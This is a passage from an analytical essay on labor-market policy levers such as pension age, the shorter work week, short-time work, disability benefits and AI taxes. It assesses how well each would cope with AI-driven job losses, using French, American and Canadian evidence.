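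The argument for the lower pension age soon had little to do with jobs. Daniel (2023), in *Considérations sur la gauche et l'âge de départ à la retraite*, traces how the French left came to see it as a tool of employment policy and later as a symbol of social progress. The 1982 reform already referred to a "droit au repos", a right to rest that workers earn by a normal career, as quoted in La retraite en clair's *Panorama des réformes et des grandes nouveautés retraite*. Once people think of the pension age as a right, evidence that early retirement did not help the young is no longer a reason to give it up.

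For almost thirty years no French government changed the retirement age. Reforms in 1993 and 2003 made people contribute for longer instead. In 2010, during the financial crisis, the government chose to raise the age because that would save money faster. *Les règles de liquidation* (2025), from DREES, the social affairs ministries' statistics office, describes a gradual rise from 60, for people born before July 1951, to 62, for those born from 1955. An April 2023 law was meant to raise the age to 64, adding three months for each birth year.

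Cercle de l'Épargne's *Les retraites en France de 1991 au conclave de 2025* (2025) contrasts the 1993 pension reform, which passed quietly in the summer, with the 2023 reform, which met violent protests, and concludes that the French are less and less willing to give up rights they regard as acquired.

In October 2025 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu, who had no majority in parliament, promised to suspend the 2023 law. The National Assembly voted for the suspension on December 16. The retirement age has been 62 years and nine months since September 1, 2026, and will start rising again in January 2028. Service Public's *Suspension of pension reform* (2026) shows that most people born between 1964 and 1968 can retire three months earlier, and that the age of 64 will first apply to those born in 1969.

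The suspension slightly reduces the labor supply, although its purpose was to keep a government in office. In *Réforme et suspension de la réforme des retraites*, from the economic research institute OFCE, Dauvin (2026) estimates that the labor force will be about 88,000 people smaller in 2030 than under the 2023 law, with a long-run difference of only about 2,000. Dauvin calls the initial fall in unemployment mostly "accounting" because it comes from a smaller labor force rather than new jobs.

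The Senate, where the right and center have a majority, tried to end the suspension this autumn. Leduc (2026) reports in *Retraites* that its amendment would have made 2.2 million people wait three to six months longer and saved €600 million in 2027, against a social security deficit of more than €12 billion. Leduc expected the amendment to fail because the left and the far-right National Rally can block it in the National Assembly, and a government without a majority could fall if it forced the measure through. The Senate still voted to restore the 2023 reform. Jacquot (2026) reports in *Budget 2027 de la Sécurité sociale* that a committee of both chambers failed to find a compromise on November 26, and the budget went back to the Assembly. The suspension remains in force, and the 2027 presidential election could bring another reform.

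France took about a year to lower its retirement age from 65 to 60. It began raising the age again in 2011, and on the present timetable the age will reach 64 in 2033, fifty years after the cut.

The Senate's figures help explain why. The 2.2 million people who lose out know who they are, and many have already planned their last year at work, while the gain is small compared with the deficit. Raising the age can also increase unemployment before it helps. Dauvin cites a model in which adding three months to the retirement age per birth year raises the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points in the first year, 0.2 in the second and 0.4 in the third. A government that lowered the age to fight unemployment will therefore find that change hardest to reverse while unemployment is high.

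### How governments worked around the 35-hour week

No French government has repealed the 35-hour law. The center-right government that took office in 2002 disliked it, but many large firms had already signed agreements that gave them more flexible schedules in return for shorter hours, and staff valued the extra days off. So ministers made longer hours easier and cheaper.

In 2003 the French government raised the default limit on overtime from 130 hours a year per worker to 180. That allowed four hours of overtime a week for 45 weeks, enough for a firm to go back from the 35-hour week to the old 39-hour week all year. The limit rose again, to 220 hours, at the end of 2004. From October 2007, under President Nicolas Sarkozy, workers paid no income tax and almost no social contributions on overtime pay. A Socialist government ended these exemptions in 2012, and President Emmanuel Macron's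 government brought most of them back in 2019. A 2016 law let company agreements cut the overtime premium from 25% to as little as 10%.

In the official accounts for 2007, the ministry counted relief on low wages and part-time work among its general employment measures. For 2011, *Les dépenses de l'État en faveur du travail et de l'emploi* (Dares, 2014) lists relief on low wages and overtime. The state had first paid employers to shorten the week, and by 2011 it was also paying people to work past the new limit. Full-time employees in France usually work about 39 hours a week, the legal limit before the reform.

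Reversing a policy through exemptions can cost more than keeping or repealing it. The payroll relief continued after exemptions had undone the rule it was supposed to compensate for.

### What happens if nobody decides

The levers differ in what happens when a government does nothing.

| Lever | If the government does nothing | What ending it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-time work | Extensions lapse on a fixed date, and most workers return to full hours | Nothing |
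| Temporary early-retirement scheme | It closes to new applicants, and those already in it stay until their pension | Nothing |
| Lower pension age | Every later generation gets it | A new law and years of phasing in |
| Disability benefit | Most recipients keep it until pension age | Stricter entry, then a long wait while the rolls shrink |
| Shorter legal week | It continues | Repeal, or exemptions |
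| Longer schooling | Each student leaves after the course | Closing places or lowering the leaving age |

France's solidarity contracts, an early retirement scheme that let people stop work at 55, took new entrants for only two years. The pension age of 60, introduced just as the contracts ended, lasted until 2011. West Germany's pre-retirement law was also temporary and expired in 1988.

Governments can extend a measure past its end date, as Germany has repeatedly done with Kurzarbeit, but somebody has to propose each extension and defend its cost, as the labor ministry had to in 2025. A pension age stays in place unless a politician who wants to change it persuades others.

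The Dutch disability reforms show that an entitlement shrinks slowly even under strict new rules, because most people already on the benefit keep it. Long stays on a benefit also raise its cost. With the example's figures, and if the vacated job is not refilled, a worker who retires at 60 costs €225,000 by 65, while one who goes onto a disability benefit at 45 costs €900,000.

OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 proposes a lever that expires. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), unemployment benefits and wage insurance would rise automatically when measures of AI displacement crossed preset thresholds, then phase out when conditions stabilized. The choice of measure matters, because a trigger based on the official unemployment rate would switch off if displaced people left the labor force.

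### Aging pushes the other way

Aging populations are making governments keep people at work longer, even as some politicians look for ways to share out a shrinking amount of work. Denmark's parliament voted in 2025 to raise the pension age to 70 by 2040. Britain began raising its pension age from 66 to 67 in April 2026, and China started raising its retirement ages in 2025 for the first time since the 1950s.

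France faces the same pressure despite the suspension. Its pensions advisory council projected in June 2026 that the system's deficit would reach 2.4% of GDP in 2070, up from 1.4% in the previous projection, largely because of falling birth rates. Bernard (2026), in *Retraite*, reports that the council's figures could point to a pension age of 68. Projections to 2070 are fragile, but every recent French government has had to respond to similar ones. Journal du Net's *Un rapport remis au gouvernement recommande de conserver un âge légal* (2026) reports that a September report to the government advised keeping a legal retirement age in any future reform, to avoid penalizing people with interrupted careers.

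In the United States, the Social Security trust fund will run out in 2032, after which benefits would fall by 22% unless Congress acts. The economist Geoffrey Sanzenbacher of Boston College notes that many proposed fixes would raise the retirement age, one of them only for the top 40% of earners, who can usually work longer.

Sanzenbacher, in *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned*, tested whether that is still true. He used the survey behind the US unemployment rate to follow workers aged 55 and over for a year at a time, and compared people in jobs with more and less AI exposure before and after ChatGPT appeared. The share who stopped working rose more in the exposed jobs. His model predicts that the chance of stopping work hardly changes for painters, but rises by 9% to 16% in jobs with middling exposure and by more than 25% for computer programmers. If 8% of older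 programmers normally stopped in a year, that would make it about 10%.

These predictions are based on a few years of data, including the technology industry's layoffs after its pandemic hiring boom. The figures also don't separate people who chose to retire from those who lost their jobs. But AI may be speeding up the exits of the highly paid workers whom reformers would ask to stay longest.

### A tax base made of wages

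Wages fund most of these levers. Payroll contributions finance Kurzarbeit, American disability insurance and most of France's pensions. Schooling is the main exception because it relies on general taxes, but much of that revenue comes from wages too.

Suppose a country's wages total €600 billion and its profits and other capital income €400 billion. A 20% levy on wages raises €120 billion for pensions and benefits. If AI moves €60 billion from wages to profits, the same levy raises €108 billion. The government would need a 22.2% levy to raise €120 billion again, or 24.4% if spending also grew by a tenth because more people had left work. Either increase makes labor more expensive and gives employers another reason to automate. A 20% levy on the extra profits would replace the lost €12 billion, if the government could collect it.

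OpenAI accepts this reasoning in its paper and proposes relying less on payroll taxes and more on taxes on capital gains and corporate income. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* quotes the paper's calls for company taxes on "sustained AI-driven returns" and for "taxes related to automated labor". Firms that kept and retrained staff would receive incentives linked to wages. A public fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses and pay the returns to citizens, though the paper doesn't specify how to finance it. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome, and The Next Web reads the paper partly as an attempt to shape regulation before others do.

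Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in Congress on August 6, 2026. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), large AI companies would owe the higher of 2% of the value of their tokens (the small units of text that AI models process) and 3% of their AI revenue. These rates would increase as unemployment rises above 5%.

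The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would fund jobs in house building, infrastructure, and child and elder care rather than pay people to leave work. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) says the tax would also help offset the tax break companies get when they automate a job.

Employers pay less tax on software than on workers, and the bill's 3% tax would close little of that gap. An American employer owes 7.65% in payroll tax on a $60,000 salary, or $4,590, and no equivalent tax on software. If the firm replaced the worker with $10,000 of AI services and the supplier passed on the 3% tax, the firm would pay $300 more. The rate would have to be about 46% to make up for the lost payroll tax.

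The tax would also raise modest sums. Each $100 billion of taxed revenue would yield $3 billion, enough for about 60,000 jobs at $50,000 each. Its rising rate has the same weakness as any other trigger tied to the official unemployment rate.

Another plan, from Senator Sanders, is a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give the public shares in them. The resulting sovereign wealth fund would pay dividends and support housing, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax the electricity that data centers use. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called a 3% tax on revenue from AI models a "reasonable solution to the problem", although it would cost his company money. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists these and many other proposals, including taxes on chips and data and equal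 tax treatment of labor and capital.

Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports that others urge more caution, with good reason. A token tax falls equally on a laboratory that uses AI to find a drug and an office that uses it to replace clerks. Under the bill, companies that run freely available models would pay only if they use the models to cut workforce costs, so officials would have to judge why a firm installed its software.

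Economists generally prefer to tax profits or incomes instead of the tools that produce them, because a tax on tools makes the whole economy less productive. But in a model by Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, a tax on robots makes sense only until the workers who trained for routine jobs have retired.

Taxes on capital are hard to collect steadily. Companies can move profits abroad, investors can put off selling shares, and receipts from capital gains swing with the stock market, while pensions must be paid every month. With unemployment at 4%, American jobs figures do not yet show the loss of wage income that would justify a new tax base.

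Funding benefits with a tax on AI companies instead of workers' wages would also make them easier for a government to end, and so riskier for a 58-year-old to retire on. Roosevelt defended paying for Social Security out of wages by saying that, with those contributions in place, "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". People who have paid in believe they have earned the benefit.

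## How well the levers fit rapid AI automation

Workers paid for those benefits over decades in which machines replaced labor fairly slowly. The factory week that Leontief described shrank by about 0.6% a year between 1870 and the mid-1940s. AI could reduce the need for labor several times faster. It may also affect different people, eliminate work permanently, and reach many occupations at once.

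### How fast the week would have to shrink

Suppose AI removes 3% of labor demand every year and nothing offsets it. To keep the same number of people at work after ten years, the 40-hour week would have to fall to

**40 × 0.97^10 ≈ 29.5 hours**

At 0.6% a year, a cut of that size would take about 50 years. The table applies other rates to the 163.6 million Americans at work in October 2026.

| Net fall in labor demand per year | Week needed after ten years | Or jobs lost after ten years, at today's hours |
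|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 37.7 hours | 10 million |
| 1% | 36.2 hours | 16 million |
| 3% | 29.5 hours | 43 million |
| 5% | 23.9 hours | 66 million |

These rates are net of sales growth. If AI raised output per hour by 3.1% a year and sales grew by 2% a year, firms would need only about 1% fewer hours each year. American employment figures so far show no fall close to 3%.

Working hours can fall quickly when they have to. The American factory week fell by 26% between June 1930 and June 1932, but workers' pay fell too. A cut of that size would shorten a 40-hour week to 29.5 hours, and keeping weekly pay the same would raise the hourly wage by 36%. Few firms could afford that unless their output per hour had risen by about as much.

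The 32-hour week in the Sanders and Takano bill would offset a 3% yearly fall in the labor needed for a little over seven years. The levers that take people out of the labor force would run out sooner, because a 3% fall is 4.9 million jobs in the first year. One more year of education for every 18-year-old would remove about 2 million people from the labor force, one time. All 7.2 million people on American disability insurance equal about a year and a half of such losses.

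AI is improving far faster than any of these rates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

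Those are mostly software tasks whose answers a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Most office jobs mix checkable work with judgment, so a tenfold longer time horizon does not mean ten times as many lost jobs.

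Forecasts of full automation differ by decades. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good forecasting record. They estimated when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

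Someone who is 18 now would be 31 in 2039 and 57 in 2065, so the same person might need retraining in the first case or an early pension in the second. The date is also a poor guide to when jobs will disappear. The definition allows AI to cost up to five times as much as human labor, and few employers would switch at that price. AI that did 60% of office tasks cheaply would not meet the definition but could still displace millions of people.

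The panel may be too cautious. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. A model reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed.

### Who loses work first

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known American evidence. It uses records from the payroll company ADP for the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), up from a shortfall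 of 15% a year earlier.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The gap for young workers came mainly from firms hiring fewer of them, and it was concentrated in occupations where people have AI do tasks rather than assist with them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. It shrinks when they control for the education each occupation requires, it is smaller in national surveys, and some of it predates ChatGPT. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) attribute the gap to remote work, which may make beginners harder to train. Using data on 243 million hires in four English-speaking countries, they show that the jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones that moved to remote work after the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after controlling for remote work, so it isn't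 clear which explanation is right.

Evidence from France and Canada conflicts on how AI affects young people's employment. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, examines French hires and departures, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports its figures for people aged 21 to 29. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) describes an analysis by Statistics Canada economists of labor force surveys from 2006 to August 2026.

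| Young workers, since late 2022 | Jobs most exposed to AI | Least exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| France, permanent hires | −28% | −7.5% |
| France, permanent contracts ended | −23% | −6% |
| Canada, hiring rate | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

The French gap amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year. In Canada, youth hiring fell more in the jobs that AI affects least, the opposite of what AI would be expected to cause. Yet the Bank of Canada found that people who lost a job in an occupation highly exposed to AI had more trouble finding another than such people did before 2020. Both Canadian results can be true, because most new hires come from school or another job, not from unemployment.

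French firms that use AI heavily have not cut their total staff more than other firms. They hire fewer people, and fewer people leave. If firms respond to AI by leaving posts empty, they will refill a smaller share of the jobs that early retirees leave, just when a government would be relying on them to do so.

Americans aged 55 and over in exposed jobs have also been leaving work more often since ChatGPT appeared. Sanzenbacher (2026), in *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, shows where they went, using data from 2014 to 2025 without the pandemic. One standard deviation more AI exposure was associated with these changes:

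| What happened within a year | Change in yearly chance (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Stopped working | +0.50 |
| Became unemployed | +0.28 |
| Left the labor force | +0.28 (not statistically significant) |
| Described themselves as retired | +0.02 |

Normally 12% to 14% of these workers stop working in a year, so the effect is small and could easily be invisible in ADP's headcounts. It differs from what Hudomiet and Willis found for office computers, which pushed older people out of the labor force without raising unemployment. In Sanzenbacher's data, the clear increase is among people still looking for work. An early pension would remove them from the unemployment count. Some would be glad of it, but others would become hidden unemployed. Some may retire later anyway if they don't find work, which a one-year comparison can't show.

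None of the levers fits a 23-year-old who has never had a job. She has no hours for short-time work to subsidize or a shorter week to reduce, and she has not contributed long enough to qualify for most insurance benefits. She can go to college, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is best at the written, standardized knowledge that formal education provides. Employment grew fastest among experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge learned on the job. If they are right, she needs paid work experience more than another year of college.

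### Whether the work comes back

Once software does a task cheaply and well, an employer has little reason to give it back to a person. Some tasks may return because AI made expensive mistakes, or because a regulator or customer insisted on a human. Many would return only if AI became worse or more expensive, and METR's results suggest the opposite. Short-time work suits temporary losses of work, so it is a poor match for most of the work that AI automates.

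At the time, though, a firm may not know whether it is facing a slump or automation. Output is one clue. In a slump, a firm produces less and needs fewer hours, whereas a firm that has automated tasks produces as much as before in fewer hours. But output doesn't distinguish the two when a firm's customers switch to AI. For example, if a translation agency's clients start using AI themselves, its orders fall just as they would in a recession.

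Even national statistics can leave it unclear whether AI is reducing hiring. In Canada, the hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9% between 2022 and 2026. AI may have caused the drop, but the rate had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Statistics Canada study, thinks firms may simply have been correcting their pandemic hiring.

Waiting helps show which firms have a temporary problem. Suppose half of the firms that apply for short-time work have one, and 70% of those recover in any six months, while the other firms do not recover. If a firm has not recovered after six months, the chance that its problem is temporary is 23%. After a year it is 8%. This supports the IAB's proposal to charge firms more if they stay on the scheme for a long time.

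Workers have to decide with even less information, and some of their choices are hard to reverse. A student who picks the wrong course can change it after a year, but a 60-year-old who takes a pension because AI seems about to replace her will struggle to return to work if it doesn't.

### Many occupations at once

Most past automation affected a few sectors while others grew. In the German counties that Dauth and colleagues studied, new service jobs made up for the manufacturing jobs that robots displaced. The more occupations shrink at once, the harder the remaining ones have to work to make up the loss. If occupations with a share *s* of all jobs lose a fraction *d* of them, the rest must grow by

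**s × d ÷ (1 − s)**

If a fifth of jobs are in shrinking occupations and those occupations lose 10% of their jobs, the other occupations need to grow by 2.5% to keep total employment constant. With the same 10% loss, they need to grow by 15% if shrinking occupations hold 60% of jobs, and by 40% if they hold 80%.

The shock has been narrow so far. In the ADP sample, employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs grew by about 4% between late 2022 and mid-2026. If the shock became broad, early retirement would leave few vacancies worth filling, and colleges would not know which occupations to train people for. The Dutch disability scheme of the 1980s eased a shift from industry to services, but in a broad shock younger workers might have no growing sector to move into.

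A shorter work week does not depend on other sectors growing. Work-sharing fails when unemployed people lack the skills of the workers whose hours fall, but a broad AI shock could remove this old weakness. If AI displaces accountants, for example, unemployed accountants will be available to take over the hours that other accountants give up.

### The case for leaving the labor supply alone

Many economists would object that governments have no reason to shrink the labor supply, because new work and aging populations will keep labor scarce. Some early evidence supports them. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) found in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* that French firms increased employment and sales after adopting AI, and that employment grew even in occupations researchers had classed as replaceable. Employment rose where firms used AI for computer security and fell where they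 used it for administration. Some of the growth may have come at the expense of rival firms, so the national effect could be smaller.

A shrinking workforce could absorb some of the automation. The American labor force shrank by about 1 million people, or 0.6%, in the year to November 2026, the same yearly rate at which the factory week once fell. If AI reduced labor demand no faster than that, the number of workers would fall about as fast as the need for them, and no lever would be necessary. Older populations also need more care, much of it physical and personal work that chatbots can't do. But low immigration explains part of the American decline, and a later government could admit more immigrants.

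The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) is more cautious. It describes the overall effect on jobs as uncertain and concludes that some workers will probably need public help to change occupations. For example, a town can have too few nurses and too many translators for years.

The optimistic view also depends on people staying better than machines at new tasks. That was a safe assumption when each machine did one narrow job, but a general AI system might learn a new task before people do.

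If labor stays scarce, a government that had lowered its pension age would be paying people to leave jobs that employers badly wanted to fill. The objection is therefore strongest against the levers that are hardest to reverse.

### Rating the levers

The ratings below are judgments about fit, with reasons drawn from how each lever has worked so far.

| Lever | Speed | People affected so far | Permanence | Breadth |
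|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier retirement | Good: people can leave within months | Poor: the largest gap is at ages 22 to 25 | Fair: a secure income, but hard to undo if the work returns | Poor: few vacated jobs worth filling |
| Longer schooling | Fair: the young can enroll quickly, but each leaves after a few years | Fair: right age, but AI is good at much of what courses teach | Good if the skills last | Poor: nobody knows what to train for |
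| Disability benefits | Poor: claims take months or years | Poor: requires an illness and usually a work record | Poor: most claimants never return | Poor: health tests can't sort people by lost work |
| Shorter normal week | Fair: schedules can change fast, laws and pay more slowly | Poor: misses people without jobs and many exempt professionals | Good: a lasting cut for a lasting loss | Good: needs no growing sector, but strains firms without AI gains |
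| Short-time work | Good: starts within weeks | Poor: protects existing staff only | Poor: holds open jobs that won't return | Fair: covers every industry until the fund runs dry |

Of these levers, a shorter work week best fits a lasting, widespread loss of work, but most past cuts in the legal week created no jobs.

### Three scenarios

In the first scenario, labor demand falls slowly, by perhaps 0.6% a year before accounting for demographic change, and population aging absorbs most of the decline. General cuts in the labor supply would do more harm than good. The people who lose out are in particular occupations, and they need help to move into others through transfer schemes such as Germany's, trial placements with new employers, and courses for jobs that are short of staff. Short-time work would keep its ordinary role in recessions.

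In the second case, change is fast but partial. Suppose labor demand falls by 3% a year for five years while the American labor force keeps shrinking by 0.6% a year. Jobs fall from 163.6 million to about 140.5 million, and without any lever unemployment reaches 15%. Cutting everyone's hours by a tenth, which would give a full-timer a 36-hour week, could bring unemployment down to about 5.7% if employers made up all the lost hours by keeping or creating jobs. The five European reforms suggest that employers make up at most about half, which would leave unemployment above 10%. An extra year of education for every 18-year-old would lower it by only about one more point.

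No single lever is big enough to absorb rapid AI automation, and a combination would have to match where people lose work. Occupations with large gains from AI could shorten their week by agreement, as at Kickstarter, while restaurants and factories kept theirs. An early pension could be open for a fixed period to people over 60 who had lost their jobs. France's solidarity contracts were also open for a fixed period, but to people leaving their jobs. These measures would do little for young people, who would need employers to hire beginners they could manage without, probably with public money.

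The third scenario is near-full automation. If AI and robots did 80% of today's work, sharing out the rest would mean an eight-hour week. If weekly pay stayed the same, each hour would cost employers five times as much, giving them a strong incentive to automate the remaining work. Most income would have to come from sources other than work and be funded by something other than payroll contributions, because wages would be a much smaller tax base.

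The levers would then be rules for distributing income and leisure. Early retirement distributes them by age, disability benefits by health, and short-time work by who had a job when automation began. Schooling gives people time, but they often have to pay for it. These rules make sense when most adults can work and a few need an exception. They make less sense when a 62-year-old translator gets a full pension and a 40-year-old translator, with no better chance of finding work, gets nothing. A government could keep lowering the pension age to close that gap, but eventually it would be paying every adult an income.

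A limit on hours might still have a purpose. Some people would want a job for the companionship, the status or the structure it gives their week, and there might be far more of them than employers needed. A short legal working week would then spread the jobs among more of them.
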